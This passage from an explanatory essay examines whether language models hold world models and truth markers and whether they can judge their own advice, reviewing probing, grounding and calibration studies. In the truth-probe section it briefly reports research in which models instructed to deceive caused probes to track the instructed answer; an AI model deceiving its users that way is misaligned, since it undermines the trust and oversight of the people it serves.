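| Every command changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in both versions. Swapping left and right mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's path, so a probe could work out many of the new positions from the original ones. Changing every command is a harder test, and even the strongest probe lost six points on it. That probe still scored 76%, which suggests that a powerful probe can supply much of the interpretation itself, though not all of it. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings the probe had to learn but not the model's activations, so their control concerns the information condition and doesn't test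 whether the model uses the information.

Bender and Koller had accepted that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard gave their model pairs of grids that served as tests, but no information about what the grids were for.

### A bag of heuristics

Even if the board is accurate, the network may not compute it by a general rule. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game most squares are full, so simpler clues may be enough to find the legal moves. The network also used its board, since changing squares in late positions still changed the predicted moves.

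Later work, which Millière and Buckner discuss, found that Othello-GPT seems to compute the state of its board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule works only in that part of the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, other rules correct it in later layers. A person would instead learn one rule about trapped discs and apply it everywhere on the board.

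This patchwork may come partly from the network's design. A person updates the board after every move, but a network with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another in a single pass. The evidence from flipping squares still holds, because the network uses its internal representation of the board regardless of how it computes it. But a network that relies on many local rules is likely to fail in unusual positions where the rules conflict or none of them applies.

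### Losing the way in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Its example is an imagined version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

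They proposed two stricter tests of whether a model has a coherent map. The first, compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same place with the same destination ahead, since both routes leave the same options open. The second, distinction, checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that reach different places.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" and "SW". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly varied short routes, and others from random wandering. Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones:

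| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Varied short | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

A model trained on the shortest routes could therefore give almost perfect directions until something unexpected happened. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the directions given by the model trained on random routes, even that map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

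#### A good map, badly used

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion, finding that it had a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the activations that the taxi was there. To test whether the model used this map, they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position in 200 cases to a different intersection next to the destination. The model's next turn then suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and 0% when they changed nothing.

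The model made errors because its internal record of the taxi's position was sometimes wrong. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then produce a turn that is possible at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This fits Millière and Buckner's test for misrepresentation, because the internal state was wrong and correcting it corrected much of the behaviour. The repair was only partial, since the compression score stayed well below 1.

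The model's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved results on the taxi rides, but making each layer wider hardly helped.

The original verdict holds up better for the models trained on short routes. In the model trained on the shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games scored well on compression and distinction, but one trained on championship games scored badly on both. Random games and random routes cover situations that experts and taxi drivers avoid. Human writing is probably more like the expert games, since people mostly describe usual cases. If the pattern holds for language models, their representation of cleaning products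 will be least reliable for combinations that people rarely write about.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it often accepted different further statements after each, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. Later models may do better, but the result shows that a model can solve such puzzles and still treat equivalent descriptions differently.

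### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits well enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn such a law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as:

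F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already organised its predictions around masses and distances should need few examples to learn this formula, but this network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fit its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and one made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

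The comparison is not quite fair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so the mass is hard to infer from a list of positions. That may explain some of the strange formulas. But the positions do give the distance, and none of the formulas had the force decreasing with the square of the distance.

The study also suggests that the networks instead learned enough about the board to determine the legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for getting only that much of the board right. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model similarly stored intersections with the same legal turns as similar patterns, but it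 also had an accurate map. A network can therefore group situations by what may come next and still tell them apart.

### Looking for a marker of truth

For advice, a model would be especially useful if it represented whether a claim is true separately from how likely people are to write it. A model may well predict "vinegar" as the next word of the grandmother's tip about what to mix with bleach. If an internal state still marked "this mixture is safe" as false, the model could check its answer against that state instead of relying on plausibility alone.

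Daniel Herrmann and B. A. Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, set four conditions for treating a model's internal state as something like a belief. The state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model writes.

Researchers look for such a state the same way they look for a square on the Othello board. They run true and false statements through a model and look for a direction in the activations that separates the true from the false. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions of this kind that also worked on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could have been enough to tell which were true. A classifier that saw only the words was trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, then tested on statements about Spanish translations.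 It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes, which read the activations, were right 97% of the time on the same test.

#### The trouble with "not"

Researchers have found it harder to show that models represent truth in a logically consistent way. If "vinegar is an acid" is true, "vinegar is not an acid" is false. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, the probes did worse than chance. They concluded that the probes had picked up on something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

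Doing worse than chance is informative, because a probe that had found nothing would be right about half the time. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an explanation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in which truth takes up two dimensions of the activations instead of one. In a simplified version, one signal is +1 for any true statement and −1 for any false one. A second signal matches the first for plain statements but reverses for negated ones. Suppose a probe adds the first signal to twice the second:

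| Statement | First signal | Second signal | Probe's score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar is an acid | +1 | +1 | +3 | true |
| Vinegar is a metal | −1 | −1 | −3 | false |
| Vinegar is not a metal | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| Vinegar is not an acid | −1 | +1 | +1 | true |

The probe is right about both plain statements and wrong about both negated ones. Its training couldn't correct this because it included only plain statements, on which the two signals always agree. Training on both kinds of statement removes the problem. In the check of Marks and Tegmark's probes, those trained on plain and negated statements about cities were right about negated statements about translation 96% of the time in one model and 99% in another of a different size.

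How well a probe handles negation also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 got negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes from the middle layers handled them well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore a good reason to be wary of particular probes, but it doesn't show that models lack a consistent marker of truth.

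#### One marker or many

It is less clear that one marker works across subjects. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the truth directions for different kinds of task were almost at right angles, so a probe trained on one task picks up almost nothing useful on another. It also cites a 2025 finding that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, but not between very different ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that models have several truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain. If so, a probe that works on facts about cities may or may not work on advice about cleaning.

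*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that, in small models, a single direction captured less of what a full linear probe could read when the models could produce fewer of the facts themselves. Such a marker would be least dependable on the subjects where users most need a check.

#### Truth or something close to it

A probe may also track something that merely coincides with truth in its training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites evidence that when researchers told models to deceive, probes tracked the answer the models had been told to give rather than the facts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this can happen. A probe trained only on cases where the model gave the answer it was told to give cannot distinguish that answer from the truth. Testing the probe on more cases of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so researchers need cases where the true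 answer and the instructed answer differ.

Facts about cities are poor test cases for separating truth from plausibility, because the true statement is usually also the one people write most often, so a probe could succeed by detecting how familiar a claim is. A better test would use false claims that people often repeat, such as dangerous cleaning tips, and true claims that few people have written down. Researchers would also have to change the marker that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changed, as they did with the squares in Othello. If it didn't, an engineer with a probe might see that the grandmother's tip was false, but the model would still pass it on to the user.

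## The argument that an ungrounded model cannot judge its own advice

An internal marker of truth would help a model check its advice only if the model used it. Some critics think such a check is beyond a language model in any case, because a system that learned from text has nothing but text to check against. Suppose a user reads the chatbot's warning about bleach and vinegar and asks, "Are you sure?" The chatbot says yes and repeats its reasons. According to the critics, it produced this second message in the same way as the first, without any contact with the bathroom, the gas or the user's lungs. Their argument runs as follows:

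1. Judging advice means comparing it with what makes it good, which includes the facts, the likely consequences and the circumstances of the person who receives it.
2. This comparison requires some access to those things that does not run through text.
3. A model trained on text has no such access.
4. Therefore, a model's verdict on its own advice is only more plausible text.

The missing grounding is mainly sensorimotor grounding, which connects words to the speaker's own perception and movement. *Language writ large* (2025) states that models such as ChatGPT completely lack it. Referential grounding would not help, as the case of the accidental copy shows.

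### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest statement of this position. They divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a step in how a language model produces text. They call the difference at each stage a fault line:

| Fault line | People | Language models, on this account |
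|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive, in a body and among other people | Start from text and reconstruct meaning from it |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, intentions and threats in a situation | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of physics and of other minds | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Think under the influence of emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
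| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice doubts and errors, and can withhold judgement | Cannot tell when they don't know, and always produce an output |
| Value | Make judgements that reflect who they are and that have consequences for them | Predict the next token, with nothing at stake |

One of their examples is the threat "say that again and see what happens". A listener would recognise the threat at once from the speaker's voice and face, but a model with only a transcript might treat it as neutral.

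The metacognitive fault line is closest to the argument's conclusion. Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is unsure, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". On their view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a familiar phrase without any internal signal of doubt. They add that people can refrain from judging, whereas models must predict. But the text a model predicts can be "I don't know" or a question to the user, which weakens this last point. Such replies matter if they come more often when the model would otherwise have been wrong, and researchers can measure that.

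Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces checking whether a claim is true. The user gets an answer and a feeling of knowing without judging the answer. They hold that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. They regard document search, tools and external memory as partial remedies that may reduce errors but can also make the output more persuasive.

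Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. A person with a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions is compared with a bare model, without the search tools, software and users that surround it in practice, so much of the contrast comes from how the comparison is set up. They also doubt that the seven stages correspond. Comparing tokenisation (cutting text into tokens) with perceiving a scene is like comparing the movement of a pen with interpreting the legal argument written with it. Tokenisation seems closer to what happens when an eye turns light into nerve signals. Anything in a model comparable to recognising a threat would happen in later layers.

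### Writing as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give an account of how models write that seems to leave no room for self-assessment. They represent every token in the vocabulary as a point in a graph, with arrows to the tokens that could follow it. Each arrow has a probability, and the software selects the next token using these probabilities, so an answer is a path through the graph. No point is labelled "true", and settings that make the selection more or less random change only how the software moves through the graph. They conclude that nothing inside the process separates true continuations from false ones. On this account, text with no basis in fact is the normal output rather than a malfunction.

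The description of sampling is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The likely next word after "is" depends on whether the earlier text concerned bleach and vinegar or bleach and water, so the arrows leaving a point change with the earlier text. Cabitza and Colombo object that the metaphor is too crude, because the probabilities depend on representations that the network builds up over many layers. The graph shows the resulting probabilities but leaves out the computation that produces them, and any check on truth would have to happen in that computation.

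Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of moves, also walks through a graph of 60 tokens, yet altering its internal representation of the board changes which token it predicts next. Probes have also found internal states that separate true statements from false ones in at least some domains. This counts against the claim that nothing in a model distinguishes them, although it doesn't show that models use the distinction when they write.

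### Judging the news

The term "epistemia" comes from an experiment that Quattrociocchi ran with another group. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, received the text of each site's homepage but no definition of "reliable".

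The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, which employs journalists and editors to rate news sites. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, NewsGuard gives each site a score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses its owners, and considers sites that score 60 or more reliable.

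The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. The models did worse on the reliable sites: Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% of them and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%. They also wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, not because the models have a partisan preference.

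The models were almost as accurate when they were given only a site's web address instead of its homepage. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Their judgments may therefore have been based largely on what they had already learned about the sites. A person who knows a newspaper's record might judge it in the same way, but someone who asks a model to evaluate a page may not realise that the page had little effect on the answer.

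#### People and models follow the same procedure

Loru and colleagues then compared a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian-speaking adults who had no training in assessing credibility. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria. For each site, they looked at the homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on their chosen criteria and decided whether it was reliable. The comparison covered only 27 Italian sites, because others blocked the agents.

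Both the people and the agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which people rarely chose, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues infer that people probably assess accuracy by understanding the content, whereas models rely on associations between words, so models can agree with experts while judging in a different way. They mostly say that their results suggest this. In Scientific American, the researchers are less cautious and write that models "cannot carry out" steps such as considering whether a claim fits into a broader chain of events.

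The experiment can't establish that much, because nobody examined the models' internal workings, and a ranked list of criteria doesn't show how a judge applies them. The human results also don't fit the theory well. The participants were about as likely to accept an unreliable site as a reliable one, while the agents identified all the unreliable sites. Disclosure of ownership, which the agents favoured, is among NewsGuard's criteria. If epistemia means accepting a plausible style in place of checking, the untrained participants showed more obvious signs of it than the agents did.

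The agents' record is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who rejected every site would also catch all the unreliable ones. The agents had trouble with reliable sites, and they rejected 77% of the sites that the participants had accepted.

### Knowing about things one has never seen

The premise that judgement needs access to something outside text is hard to reconcile with how much people learn from one another. Few people who warn against mixing bleach and vinegar have tried it. A specialist answering calls at a poison centre can't see or smell the caller's bathroom and depends mostly on what the caller says. Cabitza and Colombo make the same point about science, which relies on testimony, instruments, archives and criticism from other people because no one could check everything alone.

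People born blind provide a more direct test, since they can't check claims about colour by looking. John Locke argued that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might mistake yellow for a texture. However, *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also shared the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

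Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to test whether blind people learn only shallow pairings, such as "banana" with "yellow". The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind, like sighted people, understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's research digest, adds that the blind participants drew similar conclusions about new objects from their category alone. This suggests they had learned something like a theory of colour as well as individual facts.

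#### Inference and its limits

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) examined how people learn what animals look like. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by appearance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

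If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have come closest to sighted people on colour, the feature sighted people found easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they can infer that bats have fur like other mammals but are shaped like birds. Such inference is less useful for colour, since nothing about being a pig or a flamingo implies being pink. It also misses details of other features. Only the sighted participants grouped elephants, rhinos, hippos and pigs separately by skin texture, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that only they judged bears to be larger than cows.

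These studies count against the premise in its strong form, because people can make sound judgements about colour without seeing it. But unlike a language model, blind people can touch, hear and smell, they live among the things they talk about, and other people correct them. A critic can therefore weaken the premise and say that a judge needs some direct experience of the world, though not of everything it judges. The weaker premise is harder to refute, but the critic still has to explain why, say, having touched fur would make someone a better judge of advice about chemicals.

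### Touch, smell and movement

If missing experience matters, it should matter most for concepts that involve the senses and the body. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) recommends looking for measurable differences of this kind, because a lack of grounding does not by itself settle whether language models are good models of the human mind.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. People had already rated the words on 18 scales. For "flower", these included how pleasant it is, how strongly people experience it by smell and how much they use their hands with it. Xu and colleagues asked four models for the same ratings. At first, the models kept replying that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings"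 experience each word. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
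| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained only on text never matched people on a sensory or movement scale. For smell, GPT-3.5's agreement with people fell short of the human level by 2.26 standard deviations and PaLM's by 4.85, compared with only 0.30 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be especially hard to learn from text because people describe it less often or understanding it depends more on having a body.

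#### What images add

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The benefit extended to touch, perhaps because a picture of a rough surface conveys something about how it feels.

However, the models in each pair differ in more than their exposure to images, and their developers have published little about their training. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better learning from text may account for some of the improvement. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much language already conveys about sensory experience, and when models that receive sensory input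 do better than those that receive only text.

These four models date from 2023, but the gap has not disappeared. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models by having them list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large, consistent gap between the models and people. It also found evidence that two of Google's Gemma 3 models have internal features related to the senses and movement. A model may therefore have some sensory knowledge that it doesn't use when it has to decide what is relevant. This would be a weakness in an adviser, because users often don't know which details to ask about.

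#### Learning the ratings

Training on more text can supply some of what an ungrounded model lacks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini further on people's sensory and movement ratings. The similarity between the model's pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no new senses. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings, raising their similarity to people's to 0.58.

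A copy trained on questions and answers improved much less when it had to give ratings. For touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the copy trained on English ratings. The model had apparently learned a particular task more than a general sense of how things feel. For taste, the correlation rose only from 0.36 to 0.56 even with training on English ratings. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human data, in which most words scored close to zero for taste.

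These studies tested ratings, such as how strongly people smell a flower, but didn't test whether weaker sensory concepts lead to worse advice. The gap probably matters little for advice about bleach and vinegar, because people have written a lot about chlorine's smell and effects. It may matter more for advice about lifting a wardrobe or loosening a stuck tap, since much of what people know about such tasks is hard to put into words.

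### Does a different process make a verdict unreliable?

A model's verdicts may be good even if it reaches them very differently from a person. A pocket calculator adds differently from a child and makes fewer mistakes. People can also reach similar judgements through different processes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews evidence that the brain encodes similarity between colours in visual areas in sighted people, but in areas related to language in blind people.

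Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes being justified in a claim because you understand the reasons for it from being justified only because it came from a reliable source. Hila argues that language models can reliably pass on information that people have established, but do not have reasons of their own for it. Hila warns that users who get correct answers so easily may stop trying to understand them.

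This danger could exist even if every answer were right. Epistemia, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues define it, also persists when answers are accurate, so its presence cannot show that a model's verdicts are unreliable. But evidence could refute their claim that models cannot track their own reliability. They propose relevant tests, such as whether a system declines to answer when it should and whether its conclusions hold up when familiar correlations break down. A model could in principle pass these tests without having a body.

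#### Where the process does matter

How a judge reaches a verdict still affects where it is likely to go wrong. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which models assessed the same text differently depending on who they were told had written it. They were strongly biased against texts attributed to Chinese authors. The news experiment found a similar problem with right-leaning sites. In both cases, an association that may have helped with some judgements distorted others.

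A model that reviews its own advice may approve whatever sounds like good advice, including its own mistakes. A check is useful only if it gives a different result when the advice is bad. Text can provide such a check. For example, a table of incompatible chemicals is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the model's advice. Asking the model "Are you sure?" may not provide one, because the same false belief about bleach could produce both the advice and the reassurance.

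Cabitza and Colombo would add that a telescope doesn't perceive and a database doesn't remember its own past, yet both contribute to knowledge when people use them with suitable controls. This is a good reason to assess the model, tools and users together. But if people do the checking, a good result shows that they can get trustworthy advice with a model's help, without showing whether the model could have judged the advice itself.

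### Four abilities under one name

Judging advice takes at least four abilities, which the argument from grounding treats as one. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A pharmacist who doesn't care about a customer can still spot a dangerous dose that a devoted parent might miss. A lack of grounding affects these abilities differently.

To know when an answer is likely to be right, a person or model needs some signal that is usually stronger for right answers than for wrong ones. A student can learn from marked tests which subjects to be less confident about, and developers can train a model on whether its earlier answers were correct. Neither the student nor the model needs to perceive what the questions are about, so a lack of grounding is a weak reason to think a model cannot judge when its answers are likely to be right.

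Finding faults in an answer requires comparing it with something else, such as established chemistry, the user's question or another part of the same answer. Most of this material is available as text. A model could notice from the text alone that it recommended vinegar in one step and bleach in the next, but someone would have to tell it that the bathroom window is stuck.

To fit advice to a person, a model needs situational information, meaning facts about the user and the circumstances, which it may not have. General text can't show whether a particular user has asthma. The argument is strongest here, but the model is missing a particular fact that it could get through text. The specialist at the poison centre doesn't know about the caller's asthma either until the caller mentions it, and a chatbot can also ask.

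More information would not make a model care how its advice turns out. A model that could watch the bathroom through a camera and measure the chlorine in the air might still be indifferent to whether the user breathed it in. Quattrociocchi and colleagues place caring under motivation and value, separately from grounding. Anyone who thinks good judgement requires caring therefore has to argue for that separately.

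## Whether a model knows when its answer is likely to be right

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it signals which of its answers to doubt. For example, it might express certainty that bleach and vinegar shouldn't be mixed but doubt about an unfamiliar brand of descaler. The argument from grounding doesn't rule out such a signal, and researchers have several ways to look for one.

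### Calibration and the Brier score

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. Checking this requires grouping days by forecast and counting the wet ones, since a single dry day does not prove a 70% forecast wrong.

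The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about cleaning, and only the last is wrong, because vinegar damages marble. The table compares three ways it could have set its confidence:

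| Claim | Outcome | Always 75% | Varied | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar releases chlorine from bleach | right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Ammonia reacts dangerously with bleach | right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Vinegar removes limescale | right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Vinegar is safe on marble | wrong | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A chatbot that always says 75% is perfectly calibrated here, since three of its four claims are right, but it doesn't warn the owner of a marble worktop, as the chatbot with varied confidence does. A chatbot that is always certain scores 0.25, the same as one that always says 50%.

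Judging advice therefore takes discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Asking, repeating and reading the probabilities

A language model's confidence is harder to identify than that of a forecaster, who announces a number. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three methods of measuring it and ask whether the resulting numbers reveal a credence, a mental state that represents how strongly someone believes a claim. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences.

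The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in a claim, for example that vinegar releases chlorine from bleach. Keeling and Street object that the software picks tokens partly at random, so a model that replied "95%" could have replied "80%" instead.

Researchers can also repeat the original question many times. If the model gives the same answer in 95 out of 100 trials, they take its confidence to be about 95%. But the count depends on settings outside the model. The main one is temperature, T, which controls how the network's raw scores for the tokens, x, become probabilities:

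pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T)

Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and no other token matters. The model then outputs "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, even though the network is unchanged. Keeling and Street accept that researchers could settle on a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sample from the whole vocabulary. They still object that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a credence. There is also a practical problem, since a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all 100 trials.

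Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the random choice. Researchers ask whether a claim is true and look at the probability of "Yes". The difficulty is that probabilities belong to tokens, whereas confidence is about claims, and a model can express the same opinion in several tokens. With invented probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes", 0.10 for "yes", 0.15 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.03 for everything else, three reasonable rules give three results:

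| Rule | Calculation | Confidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count "Yes" only | 0.60 | 60% | Ignores other ways to agree |
| Add its equivalents | 0.60 + 0.10 | 70% | Treats irrelevant tokens as disagreement |
| Compare agreement with denial | 0.70 / 0.85 | 82% | Discards "Probably", which also expresses an opinion |

Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine the probability a model assigns to the word "Probably" with the confidence that word expresses. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. Millière and Buckner describe this gap between token probabilities and confidence in claims as intractable.

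These are good reasons not to read the numbers as beliefs, but weaker reasons not to use them. Keeling and Street themselves point out that calibrated numbers are enough if the aim is to show readers how much weight to give an answer, however the model produces them. Even if a model produced them by imitating a well-calibrated person, which would be a kind of dishonesty about its own state, the user would still know which answers to check.

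### Early evidence, and what post-training did to it

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of this question, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

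The researchers then had the models rate their own answers:

1. The model answers a question, for example about the first US president.
2. The researchers put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. They read the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

Answers that the largest model rated as more than 50% likely to be right were right far more often than its answers in general. The ratings improved further when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the question, at least for short answers. But without worked examples, the ratings were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Models of every size also sorted answers into right and wrong more accurately when the answers came from smaller models rather than larger ones.

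Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. A predictor trained only on trivia also worked for arithmetic (AUROC 0.93) but hardly worked for a story-completion task (0.61). Its Brier score on story completion was 0.43, worse than saying 50% every time. The score improved to 0.11 when training also included story completion and other tasks. The models had learned something about the limits of their knowledge, but their confidence could be very inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

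Most of these tests used base models, and post-training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same effect in an assistant they had trained on human preferences. They explain that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward.

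Raising the assistant's temperature to 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three tests. Changing the temperature never alters which option ranks highest, so the training had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. This is a problem for Keeling and Street's suggestion that a temperature of 1 is the natural choice, because this assistant's probabilities were misleading at 1.

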